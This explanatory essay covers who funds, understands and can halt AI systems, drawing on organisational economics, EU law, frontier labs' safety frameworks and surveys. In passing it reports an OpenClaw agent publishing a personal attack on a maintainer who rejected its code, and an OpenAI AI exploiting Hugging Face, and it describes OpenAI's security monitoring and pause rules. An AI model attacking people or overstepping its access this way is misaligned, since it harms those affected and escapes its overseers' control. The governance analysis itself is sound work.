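# The accountability gap between those who fund AI, those who understand its risks and those who can halt it

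## Who pays, who knows and who can stop an AI system

An organisation that builds or uses artificial intelligence (AI) must decide whether to train a system, whether to release it, and whether to keep it running once faults appear. Three groups take part in these decisions. Funders supply the money. Technical staff, meaning the engineers, researchers and evaluators who build or test the system, see its faults first. A third group holds stop authority, the power to halt training, release or use by its own decision. An accountability gap opens when different people hold these roles and nothing connects them. Funders then cannot judge the risk, technical staff can judge it but cannot halt the system, and those with stop authority hear of the fault late or have reasons to carry on.

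Proposals for closing the gap differ mainly over who should have the authority to stop an AI system. The candidates are a company's management, a board or trust shielded from investors, the funders, the technical staff, and an outside supervisor. The question arises both in laboratories that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) and in hospitals, banks and other organisations that use AI.

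### Three roles, sometimes in one person

The funders of AI include shareholders, lenders, suppliers that invest in a laboratory, and the budget holder who signs for a company's software licence. Paying for a project does not give them the power to stop it. The economists Aghion and Tirole noted in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) that shareholders in most corporations decide only a few matters, such as mergers, changes to the charter and the election of directors. A shareholder who objects to a training run can sell their shares or vote against the directors at the next election.

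One person may hold more than one of these roles. An engineer who owns shares in her employer may see a fault early but also lose money if the release is delayed. A founder who controls most of the votes is a funder who can stop a project indirectly, by replacing directors who refuse to halt it. In a small start-up, a single founder may fund the system, build it and decide whether to stop it. Such overlaps make it faster to act on a known risk, but they can also give the person who best understands it a reason to say little about it.

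### What a halt stops, and which halts are reversible

"Halting AI" covers at least five different acts.

| Act | What may continue | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a training run | Saved versions of the half-trained model still work | Yes, from the last saved version, at the price of time and idle computers |
| Refusing a release | Staff may go on using the model inside the company | Yes, on any later day |
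| Ending internal use | Code the model wrote and changes it made stay in place | Yes for the model, often not for its past work |
| Switching off a running system | Copies elsewhere keep running | Usually, though a sudden stop can do damage of its own |
| Withdrawing a model from customers | Any copies that customers hold themselves | Yes, if the developer controls access |

*The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Oren Perez (2026), recounts how the US Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone on June 12, 2026, and restored access in stages, with full access back on July 1. The government had the authority to demand a restriction, but it relied on the company to carry it out.

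*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a scale of responses that runs from restricting a model's use to withdrawing it fully. A developer can first block particular users, limit how often users call the model, filter its outputs or forbid high-stakes uses. Customers come to depend on a model, so these milder steps disrupt them less than full withdrawal would, which makes it easier for a developer to act as a precaution. At the far end of the scale, the developer destroys the model, which cannot be undone. These measures depend on the developer controlling access. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, such restrictions are largely unenforceable.

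The EU AI Act gives "withdrawal" a narrower meaning than it has in everyday speech. Under *Article 3*, it means keeping a system in the supply chain off the market, while a "recall" means getting a system back from the organisations that already use it, or disabling it there. An authority that orders only a withdrawal therefore leaves a hospital's existing system running. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, used the broader term "full shutdown", which covered the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. The bill would also have required developers to weigh the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

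### Warning, recommending, delaying and vetoing

A warning provides information but does not change who makes the decision. A recommendation also proposes an action, which the recipient may decline. A power to delay postpones a step for a limited time. For example, a reviewer might have ten days to examine a model before it can be released. A veto blocks the step for as long as its holder objects.

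Of these four, only the veto is a form of stop authority. Its reach depends on what it applies to, so a veto over releases gives no power over a system that is already running. Its strength depends on whether someone can override it. A veto that the chief executive can override the next morning is weaker than a ten-day delay that nobody can shorten.

### Formal and real authority

People with stop authority on paper may have little say in practice. Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over decisions real authority. The difference comes from information. In their model a superior and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. An informed superior picks her own favourite, worth B to her. An uninformed superior approves whatever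 an informed subordinate proposes, for fear of choosing something worse by herself. That proposal is worth αB to her on average, where α, a number above 0 and at most 1, measures how well their interests match. Before the cost of investigating, her expected gain is

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

A subordinate has real authority when he is informed and his superior is not. This happens with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the superior is informed and e is the probability that the subordinate is. If a board understands one proposal in ten (E = 0.1) and its staff understand nine in ten (e = 0.9), the staff make the effective choice 81% of the time, although the board keeps the formal right to every decision. The problem is worse when a superior has many subordinates, because she has less attention for each. It is also worse when decisions are urgent, because the sooner a product will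 be out of date, the less carefully the superior checks.

Refusing a project takes less knowledge than choosing one. In the model, doing nothing is always possible and has a known value of zero, so a superior who no longer trusts the proposals she receives can turn them all down without understanding any. Rejecting them all blocks the good projects along with the bad, but the option gives formal stop authority some force even when the people who hold it know little.

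Aghion and Tirole also consider a superior who lets work begin without her approval and can reverse it later, though reversal causes losses of its own. She steps in only when the gain exceeds those losses, so she tolerates smaller problems that she would have avoided by deciding beforehand. Similarly, a director who would refuse to release an AI model over a moderate fault may leave the fault alone once customers rely on the model.

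### Accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, such as a fine, a forced resignation, damaging publicity or a veto over its decision. The forum need not impose any consequences, as long as they are possible. Publishing information is not enough to make an actor accountable, because it obliges no particular body to examine what is published. A laboratory that posts all its test results may therefore still be accountable to nobody.

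Accountability in this sense concerns what someone has already done. It cannot halt a system, but a person with the authority to halt one may decide differently if they expect to have to explain their decision.

It also matters who is owed an account. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman (2021) distinguishes accountability to those who delegated a power from accountability to those harmed by its use. He cites research that found the World Bank highly accountable to the governments that authorise it and highly unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. An AI company could likewise answer fully to its investors while the people its product injures have no way to demand an explanation. For Lechterman, an accountability gap exists when the parties disagree about who owes whom an account and by what standard, or when they agree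 but systematically fail to deliver one.

### Four conditions of control

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) define institutional control as requiring both authority and accountability. Identifiable people must have the information, authority, independence and time to decide whether to call a halt, and must answer for failing to use that power when they should. They add that control over an irreversible decision exists only before the point of no return.

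The conditions closely match the economic model. Authority is the formal right to decide, information and time determine whether that right has any practical effect, and independence depends on whether its holder gains from continuing. The requirement for identifiable people adds a decision owner, which the model lacks. The decision owner is the named person who answers for a decision to deploy or to continue.

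Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for decision review, and demand for such tools would presumably rise if their argument were widely accepted. That interest is more relevant to their remedies, which include a written record of every consequential decision, than to the four conditions, which draw on long-established governance theory. The authors concede that none of this theory shows their measures would work.

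To control an AI system, an institution also needs a workable way to stop it. Perez examined 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found 632 in which the system was not stopped because there was no feasible way to do so. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these incidents, and technology in 126. This split is due in large part to a coding rule that classified deepfakes and similar content as cases of missing authority. Among systems that act with little supervision, such as vehicles and robots, however, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

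### A hospital example

In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys a triage model that ranks emergency patients by urgency. In the second year of the contract, the nurses move to a new electronic form, and the model starts to rank some seriously ill patients too low. This problem is called drift, because the data given to the model have changed while the model has stayed the same. The finance chief pays for the model, a staff data scientist notices the drift, and the clinical director has the authority to suspend use. But the model runs on the vendor's servers, and only the vendor can switch it off.

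The finance chief sees costs and average waiting times, but not which patients the model ranked too low. He can decline to renew the contract, but renewal is ten months away, too late to help patients waiting now. He also has little independence, because his budget already includes the savings.

The data scientist has the information, at least in statistical form, weeks before anyone else. She can warn and recommend but cannot suspend anything, so her knowing early helps patients only if someone else acts on it. Even warning is awkward, because her manager championed the purchase.

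On paper, the clinical director is the right person to suspend the model. Her pay does not depend on the contract, though a suspension would lengthen the queues in her own department. But she lacks information and time. She relies on a monthly summary in which the model's average accuracy has barely changed, and she reads it between other duties. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes a similar case in medical imaging: a model brings in many more scans, and the clinician remains nominally responsible but loses the conditions needed to exercise that responsibility. Because the director relies on the summary, whoever writes it holds much of the real authority, even though the formal authority is hers.

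The vendor could switch the model off within minutes, and the contract allows this for safety reasons. But the vendor sees only the rankings, not the patients' outcomes, so it has no reason to act until the hospital calls. A suspension would also cost it revenue and worry its other customers. The hospital does not know who at the vendor would make the decision, so the vendor also fails the requirement that this person be identifiable.

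Under the EU AI Act, the hospital is a "deployer" and the vendor a "provider". For high-risk systems, Perez explains, the provider must build in a way to stop the system, and the deployer must suspend use when it has reason to think there is a risk. Neither duty specifies who may order the halt or what evidence that person needs.

The hospital could repair much of this without changing anyone's job. It could set a rate of missed cases at which the data scientist's finding goes to the clinical director the same day, and contractually require the vendor to switch the model off when the director says so. The director can already tell the nurses to ignore the ranking and triage by hand, provided the department still has the staff to do it. If a patient comes to harm before she does so, she is the most likely of the four to face questions, even if the data scientist's finding never reached her,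 because she had the power to suspend the model's use.

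## Why the three roles separate

The hospital hired different people to manage budgets, analyse records and run a department. Those jobs gave them, respectively, control of the AI system's funding, knowledge of its risks and the power to suspend it, though nobody had planned to separate the three. Much of the separation between funders, technical staff and people with the authority to stop a system begins this way, as a side effect of dividing up work. Other forces then widen the gap or make it harder to close.

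### Specialisation and delegation

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) bases its argument on knowledge that is hard to pass from one person to another. In a small firm, one or two people hold most of it, so they can own the firm, run it and check its decisions themselves. In a complex organisation, many people each hold a part, and letting them propose and carry out decisions in their own field is easier than teaching the owner everything. Complexity depends only partly on size. A small research university can be complex because its professors know things that its administrators do not.

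An evaluator at an AI laboratory who has spent weeks probing a model knows which failures worried her and which tests she had no time to run. A two-page summary for the board leaves most of that out.

Ownership separates from the other roles because large companies need more capital than their managers have, and investors prefer to spread their savings over many companies. Someone with small stakes in hundreds of firms has neither the time nor the expertise to judge a training run, so she leaves that to a board. If a company restricted ownership to the people who make its decisions, it would have to choose managers partly for their wealth. Fama and Jensen also expect such owners to avoid risky projects because they have so much at stake in one firm. With AI, the public might benefit from that caution, which investors with small stakes have less reason to exercise.

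### A chain of principals and agents

A principal who delegates work to an agent faces a problem when their interests differ and the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) credits Berle and Means with first documenting the separation of ownership and control in large corporations, in 1932. This separation leads to conflicts, such as when managers enrich themselves, make little effort or expand the company too far. Overexpansion is the most relevant to AI, because an executive who gains standing from a larger business may release a product that fully informed shareholders would hold back.

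The same relationship repeats inside the company. Investors delegate to a board, the board to executives, and the executives to engineers. Investors see revenue and the share price but few test results. Directors see what the executives put in the board papers. Executives read summaries of tests run by engineers, whose pay and promotion depend on executives who have already promised a launch date. If each person summarises with the next reader's wishes in mind, the directors end up with a rosier picture than the engineers have, even when nobody lies.

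Principals can narrow these differences by monitoring their agents and tying pay to results, but both cost money. Fama and Jensen point out that some losses remain because preventing them would cost more than it saved. A well-run company therefore tolerates some divergence. In most businesses this wastes some of the owners' money, but a neglected fault in an AI system may hurt people who have no stake in the company.

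### Separation on purpose

Some separation is deliberate. Fama and Jensen divide a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out and monitoring the results. They argue that when decision-makers do not bear most of the financial consequences, organisations protect their owners by keeping the people who propose and carry out decisions from also approving and monitoring them. A product team may propose an AI release and ship it, but somebody else should approve it and monitor the results. A team leader whose bonus depends on the launch has a conflict of interest if she also judges the safety tests. Merging all three roles in one person would close the accountability gap but bring back this conflict.

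Fama and Jensen explain that the organisations that survive are those that give customers what they want at the lowest price while covering their costs. Those costs exclude any harm the company never pays for. This limit to their argument matters for AI because a structure's long survival is evidence that it protects investors reasonably well, but little evidence that it protects anyone else.

Separation also makes it harder for the person who approves a decision to understand it. In *Designing Responsibility*, a study of organisational disasters, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) writes that an overseer should be both independent and knowledgeable, but that much of the necessary knowledge comes from years inside the organisation and from friendships there. A reviewer who sits among the engineers may hear about a fault over lunch but find it painful to block her friends' release.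 A reviewer in another building could block it more easily but might never hear about the fault.

### Many hands

When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson (1980) analysed this "problem of many hands" in government. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, extended the analysis to machine learning.

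Suppose one team chooses the training data, another trains the model, a contractor labels examples, a product manager decides what the model is for, and a customer adapts it to a new purpose. Each contribution may pass its own check while the combination causes harm, and every contributor can then truthfully say that their part alone would have been harmless.

Dividing responsibility among many people also makes it harder to fix an organisation's faults before anything goes wrong. Thompson observes that the people who knew about a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power may not have known about it. He does not accept ignorance as a full excuse. An executive can be responsible for a mistake she did not foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly. By that standard,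 a director who approves a rushed AI release is not excused merely because nobody told her about the fault.

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) draws on 27 interviews with engineers, lawyers and other AI professionals. Interviewees often described responsibility becoming diffuse within and between organisations. A few also described people who were formally responsible for a system but had no authority to intervene. The interviews help explain how responsibility becomes diffuse, but they cannot establish how often it does, because the researchers recruited through LinkedIn and personal contacts.

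Nguyen and colleagues also examined OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision. After a volunteer maintainer of a popular programming library rejected code from an OpenClaw agent, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. For more than a week nobody could identify the person running the agent. OpenClaw's developers, the model provider and add-on developers had all supplied parts of the system, and the software's licence disclaimed liability. The maintainer could see the agent but did not know whom to ask to stop it.

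Nguyen and colleagues conclude from cases like this that some arrangements make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". This conclusion holds only while the arrangement stays the same. A rule that every agent must have a registered operator would change the arrangement.

The law may also leave the company that best understands a dangerous tool with no provider's duty to assess it. The EU AI Act's duties for providers cover the makers of AI systems and of general-purpose models. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the tools an agent relies on often come from outside companies, which count as neither kind of provider.

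### Harm that falls on outsiders

Even a company with perfect information may continue when it would be better for society if it stopped. An example with invented numbers shows why. A company can earn $100 million by releasing a model. With probability p, the model causes $2 billion of harm. If the company holds the model back, it earns nothing and no harm occurs. Counting everyone's gains and losses, the release is worth, in millions of dollars,

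100 − 2,000p.

This falls to zero when p = 100/2,000, or 5%. Above a 5% chance of harm, society does better if the company stops.

Now suppose the company bears only 30% of the harm, or $600 million, through compensation, fines and lost customers. Other people bear the remaining $1.4 billion. For the company, the release is worth

100 − 600p,

which falls to zero when p = 100/600, or about 16.7%. More generally, a company that earns G and bears a share s of a harm H will stop only when p exceeds G/(sH). Bearing 30% of the harm makes the company's threshold more than three times as high as society's.

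| Chance of harm | Expected value to society | Expected value to the company | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | +$40 million | +$82 million | Releases, and society gains |
| 10% | −$100 million | +$40 million | Releases, and society loses |
| 20% | −$300 million | −$20 million | Stops |

When the risk is between 5% and 16.7%, the company profits on average from a release that does more harm than good. At 10%, the company's expected gain is $40 million and outsiders' expected loss is $140 million. A safety researcher and a chief executive could agree on the 10% figure and still disagree about the release. The researcher counts all the harm and the executive counts only the company's share, so more testing would not settle their dispute.

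A company may bear less than the full harm it causes for several reasons. A company with assets worth $600 million cannot pay more than that, whatever a court decides. Victims may be unable to prove which system injured them. Cooper and colleagues also cite a barrier that Nissenbaum identified, "ownership without liability", in which software companies use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for what they sell.

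The executive who makes the decision has her own threshold. Suppose, again with invented figures, that she receives a $2 million bonus for the release and would lose $8 million in future pay if harm followed. If she considers only money, she should release at any risk below 25%. Her threshold would fall to society's 5% only if she stood to lose $40 million, which few employees could pay.

The calculation leaves out the benefits that customers enjoy beyond what they pay. If those benefits came to $50 million, society's threshold would rise to 7.5%. If they came to about $233 million, society's threshold would equal the company's, and above that the company would be too cautious. A company is too willing to release only when its share of the harm is smaller than its share of the benefits. That seems likely for products whose worst failures could cause damage exceeding the developer's assets.

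### Competition

Competition makes stopping more expensive for a company. If the company in the example would also lose $200 million of future business to a competitor by holding back, the release is worth $300 million to it before counting any harm. Its threshold rises from 16.7% to 50%. Society's threshold stays at 5% because the competitor gains the business that the company loses.

In September 2026 the leaders of the largest frontier laboratories said publicly that AI capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues believe them. A laboratory that paused by itself could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer, and its long-term commitments to buy computing power add to the pressure to continue. A chief executive may have full authority over her own laboratory, but the risk she worries about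 also depends on laboratories she cannot stop.

This reasoning can serve as an excuse. Thompson notes that if the common defence "If I don't do it, someone else will" cleared one person, it would clear everyone, leaving nobody responsible. He therefore treats an act as a cause of harm if, with nobody else ready to do the same, the harm would not have happened without it. That answers the moral question, but a laboratory that accepts that it would be to blame for a release still loses business if it holds back.

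How much a laboratory loses by pausing depends on how close its rivals are. A laboratory with a year's lead can pause for a month and stay ahead, while one that is level with three competitors may lose customers within weeks. Rivals can also agree to check on each other. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 1987 agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors to their missile sites.

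### Vendors who keep the switch

An organisation that buys AI may sign away part of its authority to stop it. Banks get most of their AI from other companies, according to *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* (Duffus and May, 2026). It is therefore often the vendor that can notice a problem, take the system offline and report it, although the bank must answer to regulators. Naming someone inside the bank as the system's owner achieves little if the contract does not give that person the right to order a halt, and older software contracts typically do not.

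The vendor may in turn depend on a larger developer's model. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how an update to such a base model can introduce errors into a product without the knowledge of the organisation using it, and that organisation may be unable to reverse the change. The bank's staff might see loan decisions shift though nothing they control has changed. Small customers struggle to negotiate better terms. Nguyen and colleagues note that dominant model providers set the conditions for companies that build on their models.

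One advantage of vendor control is that a vendor with hundreds of customers can notice a fault at one of them and correct it for all. But the customer still needs a way to act when the vendor is slow or disagrees, and a substitute for the system. Duffus and May argue that a kill switch "exists only on paper" if managers will not use it because essential work would stop too. A bank that has dismissed the staff who reviewed loans by hand may have the contractual right to switch off its lending model but no practical way to do without it.

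Duffus and May work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks. In the company's survey of 230 US banking professionals, about 72% said they felt least prepared for one of two tasks, shutting down AI systems or reporting AI failures to regulators. Because the figure combines the two answers, the share who named shutdown could be much lower.

### Committees that change nothing

An organisation may respond to all this by creating a committee, a policy or a register of its AI systems. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why such structures can have little effect. Organisations adopt the offices and procedures that regulators, customers and investors expect, because having them confers legitimacy. Following the procedures closely would often disrupt the work, so organisations keep the procedures only loosely connected to it, a practice Meyer and Rowan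 called decoupling.

Formal oversight can become decoupled from daily work without anyone acting in bad faith. An AI committee may meet every quarter and read its papers carefully while product teams release updates every week. A register may list an owner for each system although no one consults the owner before changing it. Customers and auditors see that the committee and the register exist. Decoupling can even widen the accountability gap, because an engineer who reports a fault to the committee may assume that somebody will act on it.

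Surveys cited in BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) are consistent with this account but do not prove it. BSI is a standards body that sells AI certification and training. In a poll by the media company Foundry, 83% of organisations had an AI steering committee or planned one, while 53% had a formal process for approving AI. Some of that difference is due to timing, since the 83% includes committees that do not exist yet. In separate data on 3,000 companies, 40% had a board or committee overseeing AI and 12% had policies for human oversight of AI systems.

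None of these figures records whether a committee has ever changed a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. A low count may mean that the committee is ceremonial, or that teams fix faults before the committee reviews their work. Telling the two apart requires looking at the faults that emerged after approval.

### How common the gap is

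Polls suggest that many organisations that use AI are unsure how to stop it. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports a poll of people working in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology, 56% of whom did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident. An earlier release from ISACA (2026) reports that another 32% believed they could do it within an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer. Among European respondents alone, ISACA (2026) found that 59% did not know.

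Knowing how fast a system can be halted is separate from having someone who can order the halt. A bank may be able to disconnect a system in seconds but have no agreement on who may give the order. A hospital director may have clear authority to suspend a model but not know whether the vendor needs ten minutes or two days. The 56% figure therefore does not mean that most organisations lack stop authority.

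ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* (2026) reports that 39% of those polled did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI, and only 12% said that it had one and tested it regularly. Asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer and 13% the chief information security officer, while 20% did not know. These answers are about who would take the blame afterwards, and that person may have no power to stop the system beforehand.

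ISACA polled individuals rather than organisations, so the poll probably overstates how many organisations lack a shutdown process. A privacy specialist, for example, may not know about a process that the operations team rehearses every month. ISACA also sells AI training and credentials, which gives it an interest in finding people unprepared. The respondents' lack of knowledge still matters, because auditors and security staff are among the people most likely to need the process in an emergency.

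The leadership consultancy Pearl Meyer ran a much smaller survey of 116 directors, executives and other senior staff in May and June 2026 for *AI Execution Puts Executive Confidence to the Test* (2026). Only 48% said their organisation consistently had clear executive ownership of AI decisions. The figure was 53% among board members, 57% among staff below the top executive tier, and 34% among top executives.

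The executives may be the best informed, since they would have to take responsibility for the decisions. Gerut (2026), in *Companies are spending trillions on AI*, similarly interprets the result as showing that those closest to putting AI into practice are the least convinced that anyone is in charge. But only 21 of the respondents were directors, so the difference between them and the executives could easily be due to chance. About a third of the sample worked in finance, and the question covered AI decisions in general, not specifically decisions to halt AI.

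Pearl Meyer also asked respondents to choose up to three major changes that AI was driving. Data governance and infrastructure was chosen by 42%, and broader technology investment by 36%. Only 11% chose decision rights and accountability.

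## The case for leaving the decision with management

In most companies, the executives who run the business also decide whether to release or halt an AI system. They have this power partly by default, but there are good reasons to leave it with them.

### What executives bring to the decision

Executives see the benefits a halt would give up as well as the harm it would prevent. In the invented example above, a release with a 3% chance of harm was worth $40 million to society on average. An official whose only job was to prevent accidents might still block it, because nobody would blame her for the lost benefits. A chief executive loses revenue if she holds back a good product and faces lawsuits if she releases a dangerous one, so she has reason to weigh both. The hospital's clinical director faces a similar choice between protecting misranked patients and keeping the queues short.

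Executives can also get a fault fixed. A body with only a veto can refuse a release until someone repairs the model, but it cannot assign anyone to the repair. A chief executive can move engineers onto the problem, pay for more tests, drop a risky feature, or release the model to a few customers first.

Speed matters most once a system is in use. An executive can order a halt by phone. A board has to convene, and a regulator usually has to gather evidence and hear the company's side before it acts.

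A single executive is also easier to hold responsible than a committee. If one named person accepted the risk, a court or a board knows whom to question, and the board can dismiss her. This avoids much of the problem of many hands that Thompson described.

These advantages depend on whether the executive learns of a fault in time and whether outsiders can tell who made the decision. Several frontier laboratories have published safety frameworks, which are rules on the tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. These frameworks show how far each company provides for both conditions.

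### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", meaning events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It sets two thresholds for each of the three kinds of capability it tracks, which are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and the Critical threshold if it creates an unprecedented one. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one.

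A release goes through five steps:

1. **Testing.** Staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. OpenAI decides beforehand which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold.
2. **Advice on capabilities.** The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, judges whether the model has reached a threshold. It can ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or tests by outside evaluators.
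3. **Advice on safeguards.** For a model that has reached a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. The group can recommend release, request more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions of release.
4. **Decision.** The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk.
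5. **Review.** The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group cannot stop or delay a release, because OpenAI specifies that its leadership can decide without the group. The leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. The group does make the final decision on whether a borderline model falls under the framework.

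In practice the group may have more influence than this suggests. A chief executive who lacks the time to study hundreds of test results depends on the group's interpretation of them, which gives the group some of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. Overruling the group also exposes the chief executive to criticism from employees, who can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

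The framework names the office responsible for the final decision, but outsiders may not learn whether the chief executive or a delegate made a particular decision. The advisers are harder to identify. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* noted in April 2025 that the framework did not name the advisory group's members, although a company spokesperson said who led it.

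In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers smaller disasters, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. If the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further safeguards bring it down. The company must also record why it considers the risk acceptable and what could foreseeably make that judgement out of date.

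The new governance framework leaves the decision chain as it was. OpenAI (2026) still describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach, and the governance framework refers readers to it for details of who decides. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for legal compliance in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible in the EU. A regulator therefore knows which company to fine but would still have to find out which executive to question.

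### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic shares the decision between its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff reported on a model's capabilities, and the two then decided whether it could go ahead. Before proceeding, they had to inform the board and a trust that helps choose its directors. The officer's main task was to make sure the company followed the policy, so someone with a safety role took part in the final decision as well as in the advice. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally.

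Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability could be released generally only after a corporate governance body judged the argument for its safety adequate. A committee can bring together more expertise than one executive has. But if the release goes badly, each member can blame the others, which weakens the argument that it is easy to name who in management is responsible.

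### A test of speed

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how quickly management can act. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. The evidence came from expert assessments and from tests run over the previous few days. By the time of the report, OpenAI was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

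Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its AI had exploited Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

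Managers also set a rule for future emergencies. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, and they do not need the chief executive's approval first. The system adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, and an outside body would struggle to impose an increase like that at short notice.

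The episode is good evidence that management can act quickly, but weaker evidence that it will show restraint. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On August 7, OpenAI was still introducing stricter controls, and it paused only the work that did not meet them. It formally rated Astra as Critical on September 1, in *Path to Astra*. Whether a complete halt was due in August depends on when the model counted as Critical and which safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI's managers decided both.

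### How the published frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The decision-making criteria cover whether a company assigns an owner to each risk, has a management risk committee, and sets rules for deciding whether to go ahead.

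Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The gap between typical and best practice was widest for governance, which covers who decides and who checks the decision. The median score there was 20%, while a company combining the best practices would have scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. If so, the newness of the field is a weaker excuse for the low governance scores.

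Most of the 12 companies did not describe an executive dedicated to risk, and the median score was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven companies also scored zero on internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final say or a veto. Such wording lets managers adapt to unforeseen risks, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to show that managers broke a promise. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

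The scores measure only what companies have written down. A laboratory could have an excellent risk officer without mentioning her, or publish a good procedure and ignore it. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's governance framework, so it is a poor guide to how those two companies would compare today. Its findings on vague wording are less dated, because OpenAI's 2026 framework still depends on what the company considers an acceptable risk.

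### A risk function inside the company

A company can address some of these weaknesses and still leave the final decision with executives by having a separate risk function challenge its product teams. Banks and many other companies do this through the "three lines of defence" model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how AI companies might adopt it.

| Line | Who | Task |
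|---|---|---|
| First | Research and product teams | Build the system and manage its risks |
| Second | Risk function | Help those teams, monitor them and challenge their decisions |
| Third | Internal audit | Check independently whether the other two are working, and report to the board |

In an AI laboratory, responsibility in the research and product teams would run from the researcher leading a project up to the chief technology or scientific officer. The chief risk officer would report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, so that bad news could reach the board even if the chief executive wanted to withhold it.

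The software company Adobe applies a similar principle by having AI governance report outside the product team. A reviewer's promotion does not depend on the manager whose launch she is questioning. But both still work for the same company, and at some level the same executives will want the product to succeed.

The three lines of defence model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which exposed widespread failures of risk management. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who had heard of the model said their organisation followed it. In 2021, 88% of chief audit executives surveyed in Austria, Germany and Switzerland reported using it. When Schuett wrote, neither the large technology companies nor the AI laboratories appeared to have adopted it.

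The model is popular, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, only some research on internal audit. In one survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units that had not been audited. The sample was small, and the finding concerns perceptions and only one part of the model. Past scandals at companies that used the model count against it, though Schuett points out that those companies may have implemented it badly.

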